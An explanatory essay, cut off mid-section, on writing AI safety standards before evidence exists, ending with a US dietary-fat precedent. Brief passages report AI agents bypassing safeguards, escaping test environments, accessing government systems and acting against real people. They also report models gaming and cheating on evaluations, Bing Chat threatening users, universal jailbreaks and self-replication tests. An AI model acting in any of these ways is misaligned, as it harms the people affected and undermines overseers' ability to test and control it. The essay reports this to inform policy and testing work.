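# Setting AI safety standards before the supporting evidence exists

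## What AI safety standards are and why their evidence comes late

An AI safety standard is a written statement of what an AI developer should do, or what result it should achieve, to keep its systems from causing serious harm. One possible standard is that a company should test each new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Another is that it should tell a government when a model breaks out of a test environment. Most recent work concerns "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

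The writers of AI standards often have to settle on a requirement before anyone can show how large a risk is or whether the proposed safeguard reduces it, because the record of AI failures is short and patchy. Engineers who write standards for boilers or aircraft can consult a long one. Public health authorities have worked under conditions similar to those in AI for decades, notably when giving dietary advice, and their track record is a useful comparison.

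### Five kinds of standard

People use the word "standard" for at least five kinds of document, which differ most in who, if anyone, can enforce them.

Expert committees write formal technical standards under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), or under CEN and CENELEC in Europe. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risk. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows it, but no authority can penalise a company for ignoring it unless a law or contract requires it. The European committees also write the "harmonised standards" that the EU's AI Act provides for. Once the European Commission has officially listed one, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Singapore wants a global standard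 for testing generative AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore pushes for global standard to test generative AI*.

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published voluntary guidance with ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the recommended steps include shutting down unwanted behaviour and confirming containment before agents resume work. The guidance's title refers to "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

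A code of practice is more closely tied to the law. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) groups the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with other government-backed proposals for managing frontier risk. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, and those that do can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office enforces those duties, which apply whether or not a company signs.

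Safety frameworks are developers' own published rules on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a set level of capability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches customers. An internal advisory group may review those decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company therefore enforces its own rules, and it lists GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it has held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

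The remaining kind is a legal duty. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). The state's attorney general can sue developers that don't comply.

Most AI risk management is still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations advised on. A practice that one company adopted on a reasonable guess can therefore become law without anyone having tested it. Lawmakers cannot simply rely on older fields either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes frontier safety practices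 as often misaligned with established risk management frameworks, in a field that lacks a stable scientific consensus.

### The government bodies that test models

Two government institutes produce much of the public evidence. The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. Its staff test advanced models, often before release, and share their findings with the developers. The institute does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains.

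AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements, and in 2026 that access looked fragile. Press reports in September said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. AISI published a letter stating that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Accounts differ on what happened in between. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes testing as resuming after a US block, while The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

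The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a part of NIST that was called CAISI until 2026. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to help industry develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Its remit also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so it is not a neutral party in arguments about how strict standards should be. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release.

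### What a standard could rest on

The most plentiful evidence comes from capability tests, which measure how many tasks in a set a model can complete. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, says these tests aim to determine whether a model has abilities that could increase risks to public safety, for instance by helping someone develop a chemical or nuclear weapon. A test can show that a model is able to do something under stated conditions, but the result may differ under other conditions. AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that raising the cap on how much computing power an agent may use changes its measured capability and even how fast the whole frontier appears to move. A test may also cover only parts of a dangerous task. RepliBench, AISI's test of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet,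 recorded improvement in several of those skills, but AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says this held only in controlled, simplified environments.

Uplift trials come closer to answering the question standard-setters care about. They measure how much better a person does a harmful task with an AI system than without it. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model. This makes the groups similar, so researchers can attribute the difference in their success rates to the model. But researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they substitute a harmless procedure, and the volunteers may have little in common with a determined attacker. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government's summary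 of AISI's results, stated that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at lab work previously out of their reach. Making a weapon would take several more steps, and Bengio and colleagues consider it hard to judge how far material barriers, such as getting ingredients and equipment, still hold people back.

Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would. A successful attack proves that a hole exists, but a failed one proves little, since a more patient attacker might have got through. The same government summary reported that AISI's red-teamers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tested, but that the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had grown roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. That is real progress against the methods AISI had at the time. Two months later, in February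 2026, AISI researchers introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Incident records are useful because they describe events that really happened. In 2026, for example, agents in a routine AISI cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. But the records rarely show how often such events happen. Scams and non-consensual intimate images made with AI are well documented, yet Bengio and colleagues find only limited systematic data on how common they are. Counts also depend on who reports and what qualifies as an incident. Under the US guidance of October 2026, as described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an agent must take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Actions that an outsider provoked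 by planting instructions for the agent to read do not count. A near miss stops short of an incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Until companies share a definition like this, they can log the same event differently.

Studies of whether a safeguard works are the scarcest kind, and arguably the kind a standard needs most, because a standard usually tells people to adopt a safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum describes frontier mitigations as "nascent". One example is the AI Security Institute's October 2026 study of whether filtering dangerous material out of the training data makes open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and modify, safer. The researchers found the filtering effective and selective, though not necessarily durable once someone trains the model further. That would support a rule requiring developers to filter, but not treating a filtered model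 as safe after release.

### Why the evidence lags

Evidence comes late partly because AI systems change quickly. A careful trial takes months to design, run and publish, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Even simple measurements soon become outdated. In December 2025 the British government reported that the length of some cyber tasks AI systems could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026 AI Security Institute evaluators had found that the doubling was faster and that recent models exceeded the earlier trend. They also revised their estimate of how far open-weight models trail the closed frontier on cyber tasks, from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven months. A committee that relied on the older figure would have overestimated how much time it had.

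Evidence also comes late because developers hold most of the data on how their models behave in training and in use. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Outside testers see only what a company agrees to show them. The uncertainty over AISI's access in September 2026 shows that a government can do little about this when the developers are in another country.

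The worst harms are rare or have never happened, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If *n* independent trials pass without a catastrophe, the highest probability of catastrophe per trial, *p*, that fits this record at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is given by (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n*. So a thousand clean trials are consistent with a catastrophe rate of three in a thousand, which no one would accept for a harm that could kill large numbers of people. AI developers can rule out even less, because their trials are not independent and each new model partly restarts the count. The evidence is therefore uneven. Bengio and colleagues judge it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but for risks from future capabilities researchers rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

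A test result may not carry over to real use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Tests tend to overstate how useful a model is in practice because they leave out the complications of real tasks. They can also miss dangerous capabilities, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in the test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Because the error can run in either direction, evaluators can't simply correct for it with a safety margin and have to work out case by case what a score means.

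### The evidence dilemma in late 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this predicament the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may introduce, and even entrench, interventions that are ineffective or harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they can leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and do not say which error is worse. Informed people disagree sharply about that.

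On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) stated in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress in recent months had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems". It added that risks were now emerging earlier, while a model is still in development. This matters because much existing testing is based on the assumption that the danger comes at release. The statement is an expert judgement based on AISI's three years of testing and research, and it carries more weight because AISI works with developers and has no regulatory powers to defend.

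AISI plans to start informally, by working with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". It says explicitly that it does not seek to impose requirements. An international network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union had taken a similar step in July by completing its first best-practice document on evaluating AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Best practice is quicker to write than a formal standard and easier to withdraw if it proves wrong, but developers under commercial pressure can ignore it. The British government did plan firmer measures on incidents. On the day of AISI's statement, Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover identifying and reporting serious incidents and near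 misses, though Infosecurity Magazine noted that many of the details were still to be worked out.

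## Deciding whether to set a standard now or wait

The argument over which error is worse became a political fight in California in 2024. The state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, writing that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) associates both statements with a loose coalition for "evidence-based AI policy", whose members want governments to avoid far-reaching rules until the evidence is compelling. Almost nobody opposes evidence, but people disagree about what a government should do while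 it lacks evidence and who should have to produce it.

### The case for waiting

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues for waiting in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He points out that every new computer system already falls under rules that governments have developed over decades. He would depart from those rules only once researchers understand AI's "marginal risk", by which he means a new class of risk that existing policy can't handle. He accepts that such risks occur, as they did with early internet worms, and that policy changed in response. But he argues that lawmakers have also pursued bad ideas, such as backdoors in phones and encryption, which failed every time and might have weakened security.

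Casado's best evidence is the record of past alarms about AI. Many people called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet by 2024 models many times more powerful had been in use for years with, in his view, minimal effects on the threat landscape. Commentators feared that deepfakes would skew that year's US presidential election, but he saw no meaningful example of this. Waiting also avoids harms that are easy to overlook. If AI already drives more safely than people and diagnoses better than doctors, as he believes, a rule that slows it down could lead to deaths. His firm, a16z, adds on its podcast page that uncertainty about future rules is enough to discourage open-source releases and help large incumbents against start-ups.

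Casado stands to gain from light regulation. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," he told an audience in December 2024, according to Fortune (2024), adding that he should have a voice in the debate but should not drive it. His bias doesn't make him wrong, but his remark about minimal effects looks less convincing now. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, disclosed that AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A defender of Casado could fairly ask whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI, and a study of marginal risk would have to answer that question.

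In the same month as the veto, seventeen academics, including Bommasani and Arora, made a more limited argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They argued that major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. As an example, they cited the EU's AI Act and a US executive order then in force, which both set thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. The academics saw no solid evidence for the numbers chosen.

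They also wanted research on marginal risk, but used the term more broadly than Casado, to mean the additional risk that AI poses compared with existing technologies such as search engines. A model that doubled the rate of an old type of fraud would add marginal risk by their definition, but it might not by Casado's, because the fraud isn't a new class of risk. So two people can both insist on evidence of marginal risk and disagree about whether they already have it.

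The academics didn't define "highly committal". The term presumably covers a ban on releasing a model but not a duty to fill in a form. They supported studying transparency requirements, suggested a registry of capable models, and wanted an early warning system with testing before release and reports of misuse afterwards. Their bar therefore applies only to some kinds of rule.

### Why the evidence may be biased

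Casper and colleagues reply that requiring strong evidence favours some risks over others, because researchers study some harms better than others. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the causes, so outsiders learned little from it. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, such as whether a language model makes harmful statements about a demographic group. Models trained not to make such statements still show subtler biases in the concepts they associate with different people, and these are harder to measure.

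A good track record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth.

The remaining biases concern who does the research. AI researchers come disproportionately from a few countries and tend to look for the harms that worry people there. In India, fairness involves caste, religious conflict and 22 official languages, which Western tests of fairness tend to neglect. Casper and colleagues also cite work by Abeba Birhane's team, who annotated 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found that performance-related values heavily outnumbered user rights and ethical principles. Industry funding is widespread in the field. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organisations by number of papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference.

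These are good reasons to think that researchers miss some harms, but there are also biases towards alarm. Frightening test results attract more attention than dull ones, and laboratory tests can exaggerate what a model can do in practice.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems ("substantive" regulation) from rules about how they go about it ("process" regulation). In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with a process rule, because the rule produces the missing evidence.

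They set out 15 evidence-seeking goals. Governments would create AI institutes and make developers register frontier systems. Developers would have to document:

- each system's intended behaviour and scale
- risk assessments, both their own and an independent party's
- plans to reduce risks to society
- the system's uses and effects after release
- security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures

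Authorities would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The other goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, they judged that the EU at least partly met all but one of the goals and that Britain met only one, by having AISI.

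One reason to make documentation compulsory is that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may find the memo and show it to a jury. A company that investigates its product honestly can therefore end up worse off in court than one that doesn't look for dangers. If every developer must keep records, and courts can compare them, carelessness becomes a greater legal risk than honest investigation.

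Casper and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that their goals would burden developers. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding practices. This answer works better for those companies than for a small developer covered unintentionally by a badly placed threshold. They call the harm from such unintended paperwork "practically negligible", but give no measurement of it. The second objection is that disclosure will lead to tougher rules later. They reply that any such rules would come about because lawmakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

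### What tobacco and oil companies did with doubt

Casper and colleagues suspect that some demands for more evidence are a tactic. They print three statements with the subject blanked out and ask readers to guess the source. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from Fred Singer's 1990 paper against climate action, and one from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047. The statements are hard to tell apart, but this is limited evidence of a tactic, because someone who honestly believed the evidence was thin would write much the same thing. What the companies knew at the time is a better indication of their motives.

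After his veto, Newsom asked three senior academics and research leaders for advice on governing AI. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), reviews the history of the tobacco industry. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers. That year tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while research they funded privately supported the link between smoking and disease. "Doubt is our product," one executive stated. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, but the first regulation, in 1966, required only a line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for this mild wording and fought a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. In 1998 the four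 largest manufacturers settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

The oil industry also had early warnings from its own experts. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, but in public the company called such projections uncertain or speculative. The engineer John Laurmann warned the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down climate risks. The Stern Review, which the British government commissioned, later estimated that inaction would cost at least 5 per cent of GDP a year and perhaps as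 much as 20 per cent, against about 1 per cent for cutting emissions.

Tobacco and oil companies had evidence of harm and misled the public about it. A law requiring them to publish their research, with independent experts to check it, could have revealed the facts decades earlier. These precedents are therefore a strong argument for compulsory disclosure by AI developers, who know more about their models than anyone else. They are a weaker argument for bans or licences, because for many AI risks nobody, including the companies, has decisive evidence. Bommasani and Singer's group say they don't assume AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies.

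The cases are also hand-picked, since the early warnings proved right in both. Cases where warnings went out too soon would support a different conclusion. One might be the US advice to eat less fat, issued in 1977 on disputed evidence.

Casper and colleagues criticized the academics' 2024 call more directly, pointing out that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not say which. They should have disclosed these ties to readers, but the transparency requirements they favoured would have applied to some of those companies, so the charge damages their credibility more than their argument.

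### Gathering evidence first

Bommasani and Singer's group argue that a government can act while evidence is weak by passing rules that improve the evidence. Under their motto of "trust but verify", developers would have to publish information about their safety practices and tests, and outsiders would check it. The law would protect whistleblowers and independent researchers, and a reporting system would collect reports of harms that occur after release. They cite an index that scored 14 large developers on openness in 2024. The average score was 31 per cent for openness about how developers reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects on society.

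They also count modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. By that measure, the case for a standard had grown stronger since Newsom's veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These were early signs of capability and did not show how much a real attacker would gain. Newsom later signed SB 53, a law that mainly generates evidence.

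By 2025 the positions had moved closer together than the rhetoric suggests. The 2024 call by academics, the California report, and Casper and colleagues all favour more disclosure, testing of dangerous capabilities and reporting of incidents. Casper and colleagues would allow substantive rules to be delayed, which is close to the 2024 call's high bar for "highly committal" ones. They also thank Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, who co-wrote the call, for discussions.

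Casper and colleagues still disagree with the 2024 call about whether to impose requirements on developers. The call recommends studying what developers should disclose and sets milestones such as a taxonomy of risks. They object that it gives regulators no specific task and that the milestones are too vague for anyone to know when they have been met. A public database that classified AI risks already existed when the academics asked for a taxonomy. The academics' most promising proposal is a blueprint that would match possible future conditions, such as a specific model capability, to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely an event is may still agree on what to do if it happens.

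Casado wants "real, thorough research on marginal risk", but his article proposes no duty on companies to supply the data. This omission is the weakest part of the case for waiting, because developers hold much of the evidence he asks for and have little reason to release it if its absence prevents new rules.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the cost of precaution

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to say what to change. By the time they know enough, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

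By the time the internet had become commercial, it was too late to rebuild its foundations to make it secure. Its designers had built the early network for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1976 researchers documented 339 computer crimes and suggested ways to improve security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines online, but he lost control of it and it compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of them within a day. The network's weaknesses remained after the scandal.

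Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse and that reveal mistakes quickly. This is usually taken as a reason to control a technology early, but it also applies to standards. A law soon leads to an agency, compliance departments and companies that profit from it, which make it hard to change too.

The precautionary principle is a more direct instruction to act. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. For example, blocking a medical AI system may leave patients with worse diagnoses, and strict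 rules in one country may push developers towards models made elsewhere with fewer safeguards. This is a serious objection to the strong version. The Rio version avoids it, but only by assuming that someone can tell which measures are cost-effective, which is hard without evidence.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind recommend "observe and mitigate" for most AI risks, meaning that a developer releases a system in stages, monitors each stage and tightens safeguards against the problems that appear. They warn that premature rules often backfire, and note that airline deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But they consider this approach unacceptable for "severe harm", meaning an incident that significantly harms humanity. For example, Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear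 explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation before testing a bomb.

Shah and colleagues prepare for a severe risk now only if they can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise. They defer risks that depend on advances not yet on the horizon, because safeguards are much easier to design once people know what the capability looks like. So they planned for AI systems that do AI research much as people do, but deferred systems that edit their own internal parameters. They also deferred "goal drift", in which a system's aims change as it reasons.

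The rule is sensible as long as capabilities improve without sudden jumps as computing power and research effort grow, and safety research speeds up along with everything else. Someone also needs to keep checking whether the risks it defers have moved closer. Shah and colleagues deferred goal drift partly because AI systems were poor at learning new skills on the spot, and such judgements can go out of date within months. They leave society to decide exactly what counts as severe harm, which seems right, since a company that decided this would be deciding how much precaution it owed everyone else.

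### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations interact. Suppose a committee could wait two years before setting a standard. The risk has probability *p* of being real, and if it is, it causes harm worth 1,000, spread evenly over the two years. A standard would avert 40 per cent of the harm and cost companies 20 to follow. Because the committee would have little evidence, its first version would be badly drawn, which would cost a further 10. Compared with waiting, setting the standard now therefore gains 400*p* − 30 on average.

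The committee could instead start with a reporting duty, which costs 5 and shows after one year whether the risk is real. If it is, the committee adopts a sound standard for the second year. The standard averts 40 per cent of the remaining 500 and costs 10 to follow, for a gain of 190. If the risk isn't real, the committee adopts nothing. The average gain is 190*p* − 5.

Waiting is best when *p* is below about 2.6 per cent, the point at which 190*p* equals 5. Setting the standard now is best when *p* is above about 11.9 per cent, the point at which 400*p* − 30 equals 190*p* − 5. Between those figures, the committee should start with the reporting duty. If it considered only waiting and setting the standard now, it would switch from one to the other at 7.5 per cent and miss the reporting duty, which is the better option on either side of that point.

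This helps to explain why people with very different estimates of the risk can support the same reporting rules. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent would rather wait, but expects to lose only 3.1 from the reporting duty, compared with 26 from an immediate standard. Someone who puts it at 20 per cent would prefer the standard, from which they expect to gain 50, but they still expect to gain 33 from the duty and nothing from waiting. Each gives up less by accepting the duty than by accepting the other's first choice.

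The cut-offs move a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Wait below | Set the standard now above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 11.9% |
| Harm is ten times larger because nobody can repair it | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 80% of the harm becomes unavoidable in the first year | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| The reporting duty settles the question only half the time | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| A badly drawn first version costs 50 instead of 10 | 2.6% | 31% |

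If the irreversibility of a harm makes the damage larger, both cut-offs fall and the committee should act on much weaker suspicions. Irreversibility can also make the damage happen early, which almost eliminates the case for gathering evidence first because the findings arrive too late to use. For example, a developer that releases a model's weights can't recall the copies, so a study that reports a year after the release may be of little help.

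Inconclusive evidence also narrows the range in which the reporting duty is best. In the table, the committee adopts no standard if the reports leave the question open. It could still write a rough one for the second year, but with these numbers that is worthwhile only when *p* is above 10 per cent, and at that level acting at once would have been better. If the chance of settling the question is below about 35 per cent, the duty is never the best choice. That chance depends partly on whether anyone has the staff to study the reports. The US centre CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press.

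The last row applies Collingridge's point to the standard itself. If a bad first version would be hard to undo, the committee should be much more confident before it writes the standard. An expiry date or an easy amendment process makes a bad version easier to undo.

This method is hard to apply because nobody knows *p*. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for British MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because there are no past data to check the estimate against. However, a committee only needs to judge whether *p* is above or below the cut-off, and an approximate range is often enough for that. The method is least reliable for enormous harms, where the cut-off is so low that almost any suspicion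 would justify action. Anyone could then win the argument by imagining a worse disaster, so the committee should require evidence for the size of the harm as well as for its probability.

### The Commons committee's answer in November 2026

In January 2026, Britain's Commons Treasury Committee warned that a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance could expose people to serious harm, as reported in The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*. The committee's remedy was largely to gather evidence by asking regulators to run stress tests of how firms would cope with a market shock driven by AI.

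The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, went much further. The committee concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. It cited recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Developers said at the committee's hearings that they would not release unsafe models. But each company used its own safety thresholds and judged for itself whether its models met them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

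The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards and called for a bill in the next parliamentary session. Several of its proposals would generate evidence, including legal powers to access models, independent checks on developers' safety claims and compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses. It also wanted a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training, block a release or suspend a service. The invented example assumes that a standard can follow as soon as the evidence arrives, which would be more realistic if a regulator already held such powers. The committee also asked for stronger safeguards on irreversible releases, where later evidence is least useful.

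The select committee proposed that AISI supply the technical evidence, ministers decide what risks society should accept, and the regulator enforce the result. Ministers would have the hardest task because nobody has yet defined which harms are unacceptable, which is one of the ten gaps. A select committee can only make recommendations, so the proposal will take effect only if the government adopts it.

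Burnham responded on 30 November to a letter from AISI, parts of which he read to MPs. AISI wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, according to the transcript that the committee's chair published (Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham took the uncertain warning as a reason to act, much as the Rio version of the precautionary principle recommends. The Associated Press reports that he wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027.

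The UK government's proposals, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, include human control over AI systems, openness about risks and independent checks on developers. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so agreement may be slow. The committee had anticipated this problem and insisted that seeking an international deal must not delay safeguards at home.

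## Dietary fat advice from 1977 to 2026

Burnham had a precedent for acting on an uncertain warning. In 1977 a US Senate committee advised the whole country to eat less fat to prevent heart disease, even though Mark Hegsted, the Harvard nutrition scientist who introduced its report, expected many people to say that "we have not proven our point". Researchers have since tested and debated the advice for almost fifty years, and governments have dropped parts of it, so it is now fairly clear which parts were weakest.

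### The diet-heart hypothesis

The committee relied on the diet-heart hypothesis. Saturated fat, which is plentiful in dairy foods, red meat and tropical oils, raises blood cholesterol. The cholesterol helps to clog the arteries, which leads to coronary heart disease and heart attacks. Many vegetable oils contain polyunsaturated fat, which lowers blood cholesterol, so people who replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat should have fewer heart attacks.

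Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, proposed a link between dietary fat and heart disease in 1953. His Seven Countries Study began collecting data in 1958, according to *Dietary Fats and Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases*. It covered 12,763 men in Europe, the United States and Japan, and reported an association between saturated fat and heart disease. Astrup, Teicholz and colleagues (2021), in *Dietary Saturated Fats and Health*, point out that the researchers recorded the diets of only about 500 of these men and did not choose the countries at random. They oppose today's limit on saturated fat, but their criticisms are fair. Men in countries that eat a lot of butter may also differ in many other ways, and observation alone can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of butter.

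Researchers had firmer evidence that saturated fat raises cholesterol. They could put volunteers on a hospital ward, control every meal and measure the change in their blood. Christine Williams, a nutrition professor at the University of Reading, describes these experiments in comments that Science Media Centre New Zealand published in 2015. She writes that the results were consistent enough for researchers to derive a formula for predicting people's cholesterol from the saturated fat in their diet. Truswell (2015) notes in *Fat facts* that other studies had found that people with high cholesterol had more heart attacks over the next ten years.

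Each half of the hypothesis therefore had support by 1977. The hypothesis as a whole could still be wrong, because a change of diet might lower cholesterol but also do some harm. Only a trial that changed people's diets and then counted heart attacks and deaths could test the whole hypothesis.

The first official advice came before any such trial. In 1961 the American Heart Association told people who had had a heart attack to eat less saturated fat and a little more polyunsaturated fat (Leng, 2018, *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence regarding the effectiveness of fat-controlled diets*). Researchers ran four randomised trials on such patients during the 1960s. In the Oslo trial, patients on the modified diet had fewer repeat heart attacks but no significant reduction in deaths overall. The researchers who ran the other three found no clear benefit and advised against the diets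 as a treatment.

Anyone who learned about these trials from review articles could easily have missed the disagreement. Leng traced 62 reviews from 1969 to 1984 that cited at least one of the four trials. Only nine cited all four. Of the 28 reviews that endorsed the diets, 23 cited only the Oslo trial.

### Two limits for everyone

The Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs published its *Dietary Goals for the United States* in 1977, and the meat industry fought it. The committee wanted Americans to get 30 per cent of their energy from all fat and about 10 per cent from saturated fat. In a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day, that comes to about 67 grams of fat, including 22 grams of saturated fat.

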